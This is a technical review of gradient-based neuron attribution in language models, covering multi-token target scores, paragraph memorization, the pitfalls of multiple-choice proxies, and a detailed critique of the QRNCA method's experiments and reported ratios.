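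With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests. According to the abstract, roughly 100 are needed to control the behaviour. The same neuron at two token positions counts twice. Integrated gradients needed more neurons for the same result, even with ten backward passes. The choice of component mattered even more, since circuits made of FFN neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the numbers that FFNs output. The researchers suggest that the activation function encourages the model to use neurons as separate units because it acts on each neuron separately.

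The paper reports the same findings with zero as the baseline and no contrasting sentence. This is encouraging for long answers, where a contrasting sentence can be hard to find. But subject-verb agreement is a general rule, and its neurons work across thousands of sentences. The paper's other example is closer to factual knowledge. In a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons seem to handle particular steps, such as finding the state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

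### Gradients and tracing over layers

Park and Jo (2026) make the most direct comparison of gradient attribution with causal tracing in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each blank, rather than writing from left to right. Park and Jo studied two such models, LLaDA with 8 billion parameters and Dream with 7 billion.

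They first ran causal tracing with noise on the subject. As in ordinary language models, restoring FFN outputs helped most at the last subject token, in the early to middle layers, although the effect was weaker and more spread out. They then computed a gradient score for each FFN output $m$, a vector with components $m_h$:

$$\alpha = \sum_h m_h\,\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial m_h}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. They averaged the absolute value of $\alpha$ over the facts and combined the scores into the same ten-layer windows they had used for tracing. As a third test, they knocked out each window by setting its FFN outputs to zero. To compare the methods, they used rank correlations, which are 1 if two methods put the windows in the same order:

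| Comparison | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient score and causal tracing | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Knockout and causal tracing | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Causal tracing and editing success | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The methods agree closely in the first row even though the gradient score uses zero as its baseline and the log probability as its target, while tracing uses a noisy run and the probability itself. Meng and colleagues' gradient maps looked scattered, but each showed a single fact. Park and Jo averaged over hundreds of facts, which removes much of the scatter.

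For the last row, Park and Jo edited four neighbouring layers at a time and measured how often the model gave the new answer. In Dream, edits kept working well in layers where the tracing effect had already declined. They therefore chose which layers to edit by trying them out, and settled on the same four in both models.

Even at the best layers, edits often failed for longer answers. In LLaDA, edits produced the complete answer for 59.5% of two-token targets but only 26.5% of four-token targets. The standard procedure prepares an edit for an entirely blank answer, but the model must also continue from partly filled answers. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers, success on four-token targets rose from 39% to 73% with the same number of optimization steps. They edited the same location, so a wrong location can't have been the main problem.

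### From layers to single neurons

Agreement over layers doesn't imply agreement on neurons, and Park and Jo explicitly limit their analysis to tokens and layers. Since an FFN output is the sum $m = \sum_i a_i v_i$ over its neurons, the chain rule gives its gradient score as

$$\alpha = \sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial a_i}$$

which is the sum of gradient times activation over all the neurons in the layer. Many different sets of neuron scores have the same sum. If one method gives two neurons scores of 0.5 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.5, the methods agree perfectly on the layer and disagree about which neuron matters. Scores of 5.0 and −4.4 would also add up to 0.6. In a model the size of Llama-2-7B, a window of ten layers combines 110,080 neurons into one number.

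The windows also make a high correlation easier to reach. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, so both curves are smooth, and a 32-layer model fits only three windows without overlap. A correlation of 0.98 therefore means that the two curves rise and fall in nearly the same places, which is much weaker evidence than 20 or 30 independent agreements.

Researchers have to patch neurons directly to find out whether gradients pick the right ones. Kramár and colleagues did this with good results, but they tested only a small set of short prompts, with the next token as the answer, in models without gated FFNs.

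## Turning an answer of many tokens into one score

A one-token answer like "Dublin" has a single probability to differentiate, but a longer answer like "As the Moon orbits the Earth, we see different amounts of its sunlit half" has one for each token, and we have to combine them into a single target score.

Scoring only the first token would be a poor test of knowledge about the Moon, because that token is "As", which a model without that knowledge might also produce. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens can give a very small score, partly because the model has to divide its probability among all the correct wordings. For example, if the model gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.5, the product is about one in a million.

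### Adding up the log probabilities

The usual target score is the logarithm of that product. For a question $q$ and an answer with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, write it as

$$F = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(t_j \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

Each term is conditioned on the correct preceding tokens, even if the model would have written different ones, so a program can feed in the question and the whole answer at once. One forward pass gives the probability of every token, and one backward pass gives the gradient of the sum.

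The gradient of this sum takes a lot of compute only if a program runs a separate backward pass for every token. Li and colleagues consider it compute-intensive and prefer a multiple-choice question, where the model only has to produce one letter. But the compute for a pass depends mainly on how much text the model reads. A question with four options of thirty tokens each is longer than the same question with one thirty-token answer, so the multiple-choice version can easily take more compute.

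With a long answer, each neuron also has many activations to score. It takes a separate value at every token position, and each value can affect all later predictions. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank. The natural extension is to add up the scores over all positions $s$:

$$\text{Attr}(i) = \sum_{s} a_{i,s}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_{i,s}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sum_{s} a_{i,s}\,\frac{\partial \log P(t_j \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})}{\partial a_{i,s}}$$

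The right-hand side splits the score by answer token, so a neuron can rank highly because of one token that has little to do with the question.

Every extra token also lowers the sum. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give −6.9, and thirty give −20.8. Dividing by the number of tokens makes answers of different lengths easier to compare. It doesn't change the ranking of neurons for a single answer, but it matters if we add up a neuron's scores over many questions, because long answers would otherwise tend to count for more.

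### How a common word can dominate

The tokens that the model is least sure of tend to have the most influence on the gradient. If a token has probability $p$, the slope of $\log p$ with respect to the token's score before the softmax is $1-p$, which is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.8 for one with a probability of 0.2. Sometimes the model is unsure because it lacks the knowledge, but often because there are several good ways to continue the sentence.

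Suppose the question is "Where does the Moon's light come from?" and the answer is "From the Sun". Neuron G encourages the model to start its reply with "From" rather than "It" or "The". Neuron S helps it to pick "Sun". These are invented probabilities for each token with both neurons intact and with either one set to zero:

| Token | Both intact | Without G | Without S |
|---|---|---|---|
| From | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
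| the | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sun | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Sum of log probabilities | −1.24 | −2.68 | −1.94 |

Removing G lowers the sum by 1.4, and removing S lowers it by 0.7. Integrated gradients would give the same two numbers if we scaled each neuron separately. G ranks first even though 96% of its score comes from the word "From". If we had written the correct answer as "It comes from the Sun", G's score would probably have been negative.

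One remedy is to leave such words out of the sum. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for models that process images as well as text. These models give an object's location as box coordinates between brackets, and they predict the brackets with near certainty whatever the picture contains. The paper scores answers by perplexity but omits these fixed tokens, because they would otherwise dominate the score. It also reports a version of the phrasing problem, in which a model can list the objects in a picture in any order, so the probability is spread over many tokens.

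The formatting tokens in a box are easy to identify, but in the Moon sentence someone would have to decide whether "see", "different" and "amounts" are part of the explanation.

Another remedy is to subtract the score of a wrong answer that differs only in the key word, such as "From the Earth". The terms for "From" and "the" are identical in both answers, so they cancel and leave only the difference between "Sun" and "Earth". G's score then depends only on how G affects that choice. In longer answers, the terms stop cancelling exactly at the first word that differs, because the model predicts every later word from different preceding text. It is hard to find a wrong explanation of the Moon's phases that matches the right one word for word until near the end.

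Neither remedy helps with alternative phrasings of the answer. We could score several correct answers and keep only the neurons that rank highly for most of them, as Dai and colleagues did with different wordings of the prompt. But this wouldn't remove neurons for words that all the phrasings share.

Feeding the model the correct answer as it goes along also gives it information it would otherwise have had to recall. After "we see different amounts of its sunlit", for example, a model could guess "half" from the sentence alone. The later tokens may therefore be of little use for locating that knowledge.

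### The loss over a memorized paragraph

Alternative phrasings are not a problem when a model recites part of its training data, because only one wording counts as correct. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of recitation in GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with 12 layers and public training data.

They took 13,450 passages of 100 tokens from these data. For each one, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and let it write the next 50, always choosing the most probable token. It reproduced all 50 tokens for 442 passages, which they call memorized. For comparison, they used 12,422 passages where it got at most the first ten tokens right. Their target score is the loss over the second half of the passage:

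$$L = -\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=51}^{100} \log P(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

This is the sum of log probabilities again, divided by the number of tokens and with the sign reversed.

They first differentiated this loss with respect to the model's weights, not its activations. For each matrix in each layer, they recorded the largest absolute derivative, which measures how strongly a small change to the most sensitive weight would affect the loss on the passage. They didn't multiply the derivative by the weight, so the result doesn't estimate how much that weight currently contributes.

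Many parts of the model had substantial gradients. The gradients for memorized passages were smaller overall, as we would expect when the model is already nearly certain of each token, and more concentrated in the lower layers. Stoehr and colleagues describe this pattern inconsistently. They write in the abstract that memorized passages have larger gradients than other passages in the lower layers, but in a figure caption they write that the gradients are smaller. The appendix supports the interpretation that memorized passages have a smaller total gradient, with a greater share of it in the lower layers.

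To find weights that matter for memorized passages but not for others, they used a contrastive objective:

$$-L_{\text{memorized}}(\theta) + D_{\text{KL}}\left(\text{other passages};\ \theta, \theta_0\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the current weights and $\theta_0$ is the original weights. The second term is zero when both sets of weights give the same predictions on the other passages, and it grows as the predictions diverge. Minimizing the whole expression makes the memorized text less likely while keeping the rest of the model's behaviour stable.

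Before any training, $\theta$ equals $\theta_0$, so the second term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Taken literally, the formula therefore ranks the weights by the memorized passages alone. The other passages affect the ranking only once the weights start to change.

The researchers next selected the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, on the order of 100,000, and trained only these for ten steps. This erased more of the memorized text than training all the weights, and it did less damage to the other passages. Training a random 0.1% of the weights didn't work at all. When they tried to replace each memorized text with a different continuation, training the selected weights worked about as well as training all of them, but replacing text was harder than erasing it.

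The failure of the random weights is unsurprising, because the weights with the largest gradients are by definition those where a small change affects the loss most. The comparison with training all the weights is more informative. But as with the edits Hase and colleagues studied, success shows that the high-gradient weights are good ones to change and doesn't establish that the text is stored in them.

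The value matrix of attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out in both gradient analyses. This head attends mainly to rare words, and its attention had a correlation of −0.97 with token frequency. Rare words can also be decisive for recall. In one passage, replacing only the word "email" with a random token left just the first five tokens of the continuation correct, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation began.

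Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use the rare words of a passage as a signature to look up the rest. If so, the head would help recognize the passage, and the text itself could be stored elsewhere. A search limited to FFN neurons would have missed this head. Activation patching, which they scored by the loss on the first token that changed, pointed to other components.

The examples they print are newsletter sign-ups, a trademark notice and code from web pages. The loss is a good target for reciting such text because each passage has only one correct continuation. It may not work as well for the Moon question, which calls for an explanation.

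### Asking for a letter instead

Chen and colleagues turn the question into a multiple-choice question by adding wrong options, and instruct the model to reply with only the letter of the correct one. If the explanation of the Moon's phases is option B, the target score is the probability of "B". The answer can be any length, and its function words are no longer scored. The method of Dai and colleagues works again because there is only one token to predict.

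The score now also depends on the wrong options. If one of them is "The Earth's shadow covers part of the Moon", the model has to distinguish phases from eclipses, but if they are about volcanoes and photosynthesis, it only has to pick the option that mentions the Moon. These two tasks could use quite different neurons.

A neuron's score also depends on whether we measure the probability of "B" among all tokens or only among the four letters. Suppose the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.5, each wrong letter 0.1, and all other tokens 0.2 together. One neuron adds 1 to the logits of all four letters. Without it, the probability of the correct letter would fall from 0.50 to 0.37, so the neuron looks important, even though it doesn't help the model choose between the options. If we count only the four letters, the correct one has a probability of 0.625 with or without the neuron,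 so the neuron's score is zero.

Li and colleagues compute the probability among the four option letters for this reason. Chen and colleagues compute it over the whole vocabulary and later discard neurons that appear for many questions, including some that promote option letters.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) examined how the model Olmo 7B Instruct answers multiple-choice questions. It found that the FFNs mainly raised the scores of all four letters together, while attention produced the differences between them. Using the whole-vocabulary score to search for FFN neurons could therefore pick out many that only make the model answer with a letter.

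### Does choosing a letter use the same knowledge?

Multiple choice is a good substitute only if the model draws on the same knowledge to choose a letter as to write the answer. A model needs an extra skill to choose the letter, because it has to connect the correct text with the label in front of it. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, compared the two abilities in Chinchilla models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each:

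| Parameters | Accuracy when scored by letter | Accuracy when scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The middle model seems to store some answers that it can't express as letters. It also scored no better than chance on an artificial task that required choosing the right label but no factual knowledge. The probability of a letter would be a useless target score for such a model.

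Size alone doesn't explain this failure. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested newer models on a copying task, where the prompt states that corn is yellow and then asks for the letter next to "yellow". Many had perfect or nearly perfect scores, including some that did much worse on real exam questions. The base version of Olmo improved from near chance to near 100% accuracy on this task between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while it was still poor at harder questions.

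Chen and colleagues mainly use Llama-2-7B. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested the chat version of this model on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt. It got 46.2% right by letter and 49.3% when they removed the letters and compared the likelihoods of the answer texts. This is somewhat reassuring because the model loses little accuracy by answering with a letter, although similar accuracy doesn't prove that it uses the same neurons in both cases.

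Lieberum and colleagues also traced how the 70-billion-parameter model produces the letter. Some attention heads move information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt. Others use this information to attend to the matching letter and raise its score. They found that 45 attention heads and FFN layers account for 80% of the positive direct effects on the correct letter. When they copied the outputs of all 45 from a question with a different correct letter, the model mostly switched to that letter. They deliberately did not address how the model identifies the correct option.

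Wiegreffe and colleagues isolated the same step by presenting a question twice with its options in different orders and copying the state at the last token from one run into the other. In Olmo 7B Instruct, copying the state at layer 24 was enough to change the chosen letter, mainly because of a single attention head. Since both runs had the same question and options, this head seems to select a label rather than recall a fact. The same layer was decisive when the task was to copy colours or to choose sensible endings to short descriptions, so the model seems to use the same mechanism whatever the question is about.

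Multiple choice may still work as a substitute despite these findings. The model has to identify the correct option before it can pick the letter, and the gradient runs back through the label-selecting heads to the neurons that helped identify that option. But the resulting list will also include neurons that only turn the choice into a letter. If these are the same for every question, we can remove many of them by discarding neurons that appear for many unrelated questions, as Chen and colleagues do. We could also run the attribution on the colour-copying task, which requires no recall, and discard the neurons it finds.

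A harder objection is that recognizing an answer differs from producing one. The correct text is already in the prompt, so the model may only need to compare the options, perhaps without even using the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), models that saw only the options did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer in 11 of 12 cases. Larger models tended to do better. One possible reason for the models' success is that correct answers differ in style from wrong ones.

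*Artifacts or Abduction* recommends reporting accuracy with the question removed as a baseline, and writing the correct and incorrect options consistently. Chen and colleagues describe sampling wrong options from the answers to other questions in the same domain. This should reduce differences in style, because every option is the correct answer to some question. But it can make the questions easier, since an answer to another question may be obviously off topic.

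The most direct check would be to use the letter score to find neurons, suppress them, and measure whether the model becomes less likely to write the correct explanation when the prompt contains no answer options. If suppressing them changes only the letter, the neurons are not a good guide to the long answer.

### What shuffling the options removes

Models are also biased towards some answer letters, which could affect the neuron scores even if the model has learned the answer. Zheng and colleagues found this bias across 20 models. On 1,000 questions where each letter was correct equally often, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. On the whole benchmark, its accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when the correct answer was always A, and fell to 41.2% when it was always D.

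Most of this preference seems to be for the letter itself, not its position in the list. For GPT-3.5, the share of correct answers found varied between letters with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the labels, so that B could come first or last, reduced this only to 5.1, while removing them reduced it to 1.0. Some other models still had a substantial preference without labels, so position can matter as well.

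Shuffling the answer texts once for each question doesn't reduce the preference either. Zheng and colleagues tried this and found no consistent change in any direction. It does help to ask the same question several times, so that each answer appears once under every letter, and then average the probabilities. For the chat version of Llama-2-7B on MMLU, this reduced the imbalance from 11.1 to 4.2 and raised accuracy from 46.2% to 50.7%. A question with four options takes four runs.

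We can work out what the same averaging does to a neuron's score. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on every version of the question and simply adds 1 to the score of "A". Using the probabilities from the earlier example and the log probability of the correct letter as the target, gradient times activation gives:

| Letter of the correct answer | Probability among four letters | Probability among all tokens |
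|---|---|---|
| A | +0.375 | +0.5 |
| B | −0.125 | −0.1 |
| C | −0.125 | −0.1 |
| D | −0.125 | −0.1 |
| Sum | 0 | +0.2 |

The neuron's scores cancel exactly over a full set of four orders if we count only the four letters, but not if we use the whole vocabulary, because favouring "A" also makes the model more likely to answer with a letter. Using probabilities instead of their logarithms changes the size of the scores but not whether they cancel.

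Three orders are too few for the scores to cancel exactly. If "A" is correct in one of them, the neuron keeps a score of +0.125 among the four letters, and if "A" is never correct, it keeps −0.375. Both Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues use three prompts per question. Li and colleagues do this so that one lucky guess won't decide which neurons they select. But Li and colleagues add the three scores, so a neuron that scores 0.9 once and 0 twice gets the same total as one that scores 0.3 every time.

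Even a full set of orders removes only a fixed preference for a letter. A neuron that activates only after the model has identified the option under "A" as correct, and then promotes "A", would score +0.375 when "A" is correct and 0 in the other three orders, so nothing would cancel its score. Lieberum and colleagues found something similar in Chinchilla's FFNs, most of which contributed strongly when one or two particular letters were correct and had little or even a harmful effect otherwise. They looked at whole FFN layers, so we don't know how many individual neurons behave like this.

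Changing the labels can help expose such neurons. In Lieberum and colleagues' experiments, a simplified version of the label-selecting heads worked only partly with random letters, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing when the labels were numbers. When the options for Olmo 7B Instruct were labelled Q, Z, R and X, its middle layers first favoured A, B, C or D, and the model switched to the correct symbol only at layer 29. A neuron that scores highly with several sets of labels is therefore less likely to be tied to particular letters, but it could still be part of a more general mechanism for choosing from a list.

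### Where gradients have the advantage

Gradient attribution can use the sum of log probabilities, the loss over a passage or the probability of a letter as its target score, because all three are differentiable. It doesn't require anyone to mark the subject of the question, and it scores all the neurons together.

Like gradient attribution, interventions can score answers of several tokens, and they don't have to add noise to a subject. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* applies causal mediation analysis to every attention head, using the perplexity of answers with several tokens as the score. Wiegreffe et al. and Lieberum et al. patch activations between multiple-choice prompts, which requires only a suitable second prompt and no added noise.

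The remaining advantage of gradient attribution is that it takes less computation to score single neurons, and this advantage grows with the length of the answer. Patching every neuron of Llama-2-7B at every position takes almost 12 hours for the six-token prompt from earlier. At the same speed, it would take six and a half days for a question and answer totaling 80 tokens. Gradient times activation still needs only one forward and one backward pass, and integrated gradients with 20 steps for each of the 32 layers needs 640 of each.

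Interventions have an advantage with long answers because their scores don't have to be differentiable. After suppressing a group of neurons, researchers can let the model write freely and ask a person or another model to grade the result, as Tang and colleagues did with GPT-4. A grader can accept any correct phrasing, but researchers can't compute a gradient from the grade back to the neurons. Gradients are therefore better suited to proposing a short list of neurons, which is better tested by grading free-form answers.

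## Query-relevant neurons and the experiments behind them

Posing a question as multiple choice lets gradient attribution work with a single probability, but a neuron can score highly just because it makes the model answer with a letter. Chen and colleagues try to remove such neurons with Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution (QRNCA), which compares scores across hundreds of questions. It scores every FFN neuron for one question, lowers the scores of neurons that come up for many questions, and discards those that come up most often. This usually leaves 12 to 17 neurons per question.

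### Scoring the neurons for one question

Each question appears in three prompts with different instructions and shuffled options. Write $f_i$ for the linear factor of neuron $i$ (its entry in $XW_U$), $\bar f_i$ for the normal value of that factor, and $P_j$ for the probability of the correct letter in prompt $j$. The attribution score is

$$\text{na}(i) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \frac{\bar f_i}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \frac{\partial P_j\left(\tfrac{k}{16}\bar f_i\right)}{\partial f_i}$$

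Each neuron's score is computed using integrated gradients from a baseline of zero in 16 steps, summed over the prompts, and then divided by $Z$, the sum of all neurons' undivided scores. The division is meant to make scores comparable between questions.

A positive $Z$ does not affect which neurons the method selects, because it scales all scores for a question equally and later steps only compare neurons within a question. It does affect the maps that add up scores over many questions. Individual scores can be negative, so $Z$ could in principle be close to zero, which would inflate every score, or negative, which would reverse the ranking.

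The formula scales one neuron at a time, as in the method of Dai and colleagues, but the program probably scaled all the neurons in a layer together. Locating the neurons for a question took 120 seconds on V100 graphics processors, far too little time for the roughly 17 million gradient computations needed to scale each neuron separately. Each neuron's score is therefore probably its share of the layer's effect.

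The formula also has no index for token position, although a neuron takes a different value at every token of the prompt. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) computes a related gradient score at each position and keeps the maximum, because many tokens carry nothing relevant and an average could hide the few that do.

### Lowering the scores of frequent neurons

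For each question, Chen and colleagues collect the neurons that score at least roughly 20% as high as the top neuron. They call this group a cluster. If $C$ is the set of clusters for all questions, the inverse cluster attribution of a neuron is

$$\text{ica}(i) = \ln\frac{|C|}{\left|\{c \in C : i \in c\}\right| + 1}$$

With 600 clusters, a neuron that appears in 150 of them gets ln(600/151) = 1.38, and a neuron that appears in two gets ln(600/3) = 5.30. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) compares this step to TF-IDF, a formula from text search that gives less weight to words found in many documents.

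The final score is the product of the two numbers:

$$\text{naica}(i) = \text{na}(i) \times \text{ica}(i)$$

If the frequent neuron has an attribution score of 0.010 for a question and the rare one has 0.004, their final scores are 0.014 and 0.021. The rare neuron therefore ranks higher despite its smaller effect on the answer. The method takes the 20 neurons with the highest final scores in the cluster, then removes common neurons, meaning those that appear in more than 30% of all clusters.

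The inverse term influences the ranking nearly as much as the attribution score does. Because of the 20% threshold, attribution scores within a cluster differ by at most a factor of five. Among neurons that remain after the 30% cutoff, the inverse term ranges from about 1.2 to 5.7, also almost a factor of five.

The neurons selected for a question therefore depend on the other questions in the collection, even if the model and the question stay the same. For example, a neuron might appear in the clusters of 80 out of 100 biology questions and nowhere else. In a collection of 552 questions from several subjects, it would appear in 14% of the clusters, so the method would keep it. If the collection contained only the biology questions, it would appear in 80% of the clusters, and the method would discard it as common.

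To see what the common neurons do, Chen and colleagues multiplied their output vectors by the model's output matrix and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. One neuron promotes "B", another "C", and others promote punctuation or words such as "and" and "while". These neurons are good candidates for removal, but another promotes the names of months, which has no obvious use in choosing an option letter. The filter also misses some neurons, since a few of the selected ones in the last layers still represent option letters.

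### The questions and the measure

The first test set has 552 high-school exam questions from MMLU, with 100 each on biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics and geography, and 52 on computer science. The second has 600 questions, with 100 each in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Japanese and Russian. These ask for a person's birthplace, employer or instrument, the location of a company's headquarters, or the country that hosted an event.

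Although the method is meant for long answers, the answers to the language questions are names. Many exam answers are also short, such as "produce ATP" or "distance decay", and none of the printed examples has an answer as long as a paragraph.

For the main experiments, Chen and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Llama-2-7B. They either doubled the linear factors of the selected neurons or set them to zero, then recorded the percentage change in the probability of the correct letter. They also made the same changes while the model answered randomly selected questions from unrelated fields. Their measure of quality, the probability change ratio, is

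$$\text{PCR} = \frac{|\text{average change on related questions}|}{|\text{average change on unrelated questions}|}$$

A high ratio is supposed to mean that the neurons matter for their own questions and not for others. These are the average changes, in percent, when the researchers doubled the linear factors:

| Neurons selected by | Subjects, related | Subjects, unrelated | Ratio | Languages, related | Languages, unrelated | Ratio |
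|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | −0.03 | −0.03 | 1.0 | +0.08 | +0.04 | 2.0 |
| Activation | +92.5 | +91.7 | 1.0 | +44.2 | +40.3 | 1.1 |
| Adapted knowledge-neuron method | +932 | +922 | 1.0 | +1,081 | +162 | 6.7 |
| QRNCA without the inverse term | +2,404 | +983 | 2.5 | +1,225 | +190 | 6.5 |
| QRNCA with common neurons kept | +919 | +328 | 2.8 | +607 | +54.8 | 10.4 |
| Full QRNCA | +77.2 | +17.6 | 4.4 | +249 | +6.9 | 41.2 |

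And these are the changes when they set the factors to zero:

| Neurons selected by | Subjects, related | Subjects, unrelated | Ratio | Languages, related | Languages, unrelated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | +0.06 | +0.11 | 0.55 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 1.0 |
| Activation | −45.4 | −45.1 | 1.0 | −31.0 | −28.9 | 1.1 |
| Adapted knowledge-neuron method | −85.7 | −85.3 | 1.0 | −86.7 | −48.2 | 1.8 |
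| QRNCA without the inverse term | −82.8 | −74.1 | 1.1 | −81.6 | −36.9 | 2.2 |
| QRNCA with common neurons kept | −59.3 | −33.6 | 1.8 | −71.5 | −8.4 | 8.5 |
| Full QRNCA | −27.7 | −5.0 | 5.6 | −56.2 | +1.6 | 36.0 |

The best-known figure, the ratio of 41.2 reported for languages, doesn't match the printed changes, since 248.64 divided by 6.91 is 36.0. If two digits were swapped and the first number should be 284.64, the ratio is 41.2. A similar swap would explain why the row above has a ratio of 10.4 instead of 11.1.

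The experiments on Mistral-7B, another model with gated FFNs, led Chen and colleagues to the same conclusions.

### Where the advantage comes from

QRNCA has the highest ratio in all four comparisons, and most of its advantage comes from the two filters. The multiple-choice format doesn't explain the advantage, because the adapted knowledge-neuron method uses it too. The attribution score explains little of it, since QRNCA without the inverse term does about as well as the adapted method on the language questions and only moderately better on the subjects.

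The filters remove neurons that have large effects whatever the question. On the subject questions, zeroing the adapted knowledge neurons lowers the correct letter's probability by about 86% whether or not the question is related. Zeroing QRNCA's neurons lowers it by 28% on related questions and 5% on unrelated ones. QRNCA's neurons are more selective but account for less of the answer.

The ranking changes if we subtract the unrelated effect instead of dividing by it. On the subject questions, zeroing QRNCA's neurons lowers the probability by 22.7 percentage points more on related than on unrelated questions. Keeping the common neurons in the selection raises this gap to 25.8 points. On the language questions, it raises the gap from 57.8 to 63.1 points. By this measure, removing the common neurons makes the selection slightly worse. A ratio may still be better for someone who wants to change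 one answer with as few side effects as possible.

But ratios are unreliable when the denominator is small. Random neurons have a ratio of 2.0 in one comparison because a change of 0.08% is twice a change of 0.04%. The ratio of 36.0 for suppression on language questions is based on a side effect of 1.56%. A side effect of 3% would have made the ratio 19, and one of 0.5% would have made it 112, although all three side effects are minor.

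The small denominators may also hide larger side effects, because increases and decreases cancel in the average. If zeroing the neurons raised the probability by 30% on half the unrelated questions and lowered it by 27% on the other half, the average change would be only 1.5%. Averaging the absolute changes would prevent this cancellation.

The large increases also call for some caution. A probability of 0.5 can at most double, so an average increase of 932% must come largely from questions where the model initially gave the correct letter very little probability. A rise from 0.001 to 0.05 counts as an increase of 4,900%, even if the model still doesn't choose that letter.

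### Specific to a question, or to a field?

The control questions come from unrelated fields, so the control for a biology question could be a physics question but not another biology question. A neuron that helps with all biology questions would therefore score just as well as one that helps only with the question about electron transport. The ratio measures whether neurons are specific to a field, although the name "query-relevant" suggests that they are specific to a single question.

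This matters most for the language questions. All six languages cover the same five relations, so the groups differ most obviously in language. If questions in other languages count as unrelated, a neuron that helps the model read French options would get a high ratio even if it held no facts about birthplaces. Tang and colleagues, who were not looking for facts, had already found neurons that respond to particular languages.

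The overlap between groups supports this reading. Chen and colleagues pooled the selected neurons for each subject and each language, then calculated the overlap rate between groups. It was between 0.35 and 0.49 for any two subjects and between 0.02 and 0.13 for any two languages, with English and French at only 0.08. If the neurons held facts independently of language, we would expect more overlap between groups of questions about the same relations.

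Chen and colleagues interpret the high overlap between subjects as a sign that one neuron can store concepts from several subjects. A simpler explanation is that all the subject questions are in English and use the same instructions, while the researchers translated the instructions for the language questions. The subject and language results would then both show that the neurons depend heavily on the language of the prompt.

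They also say that related languages share more neurons, citing Chinese and Japanese (0.12), but the highest overlap is between French and Russian (0.13).

### Flipping the answer

Changing a probability doesn't necessarily change the answer, so Chen and colleagues also counted how often their interventions turned a wrong answer into a correct one or the reverse. These are the success rates in percent:

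| Neurons selected by | Subjects, doubled | Subjects, zeroed | Languages, doubled | Languages, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full QRNCA | 12.6 | 18.2 | 16.6 | 24.8 |
| Adapted knowledge-neuron method | 1.4 | 3.8 | 14.3 | 16.0 |
| Activation | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Chance | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

I think this is better evidence for QRNCA than the ratios are. On the subject questions, zeroing the adapted knowledge neurons removes about 86% of the correct letter's probability but flips only 3.8% of the answers. Zeroing QRNCA's neurons removes only 28% of that probability but flips 18.2% of the answers. The adapted method probably selects neurons that raise the probability of all four letters together, so zeroing them makes the model less likely to answer with a letter but rarely changes which letter is most likely.

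The advantage is much smaller on the language questions, where the adapted method already flips 14.3% and 16.0% of the answers. Even in its best result, QRNCA leaves three-quarters of the answers unchanged. Chen and colleagues call this experiment knowledge editing, but they only switched the model's answer from one listed option to another. They didn't give it a new fact or ask it to write an answer without options.

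None of their tests scores free-form text after an intervention, so we don't know whether the neurons identified for a biology question affect how the model would explain the electron transport chain in its own words. They also leave causal tracing out of the comparison because it locates layers rather than neurons. That is a fair reason, but it means we can't tell from their results which approach works better for long answers.

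### Predicting answers from the neurons

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues pooled the neurons selected for a subject and used them to predict answers to new questions. For each option letter, they added up the gradients of its probability with respect to these neurons, then chose the letter with the highest total. The accuracy was close to that of simply prompting the model:

| Method | Biology | Chemistry | Geography |
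|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prompting the model | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Gradients of the pooled neurons | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Each subject had only about 20 questions, so the difference in chemistry is about one question. The researchers also replaced the wrong options with options from other subjects, so in biology the model might only have to pick the one option about living things.

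A more basic problem is that neurons that store no biology knowledge could score well on this test. The model in the last section gives the correct letter a probability of 0.5, each wrong letter 0.1 and all other tokens 0.2 together. If a neuron raises the scores of all four letters equally, the gradient of each letter's probability is proportional to that probability times 0.2, which gives 0.10 for the correct letter and 0.02 for each of the others. The correct letter has the larger gradient only because the model already gives it a higher probability.

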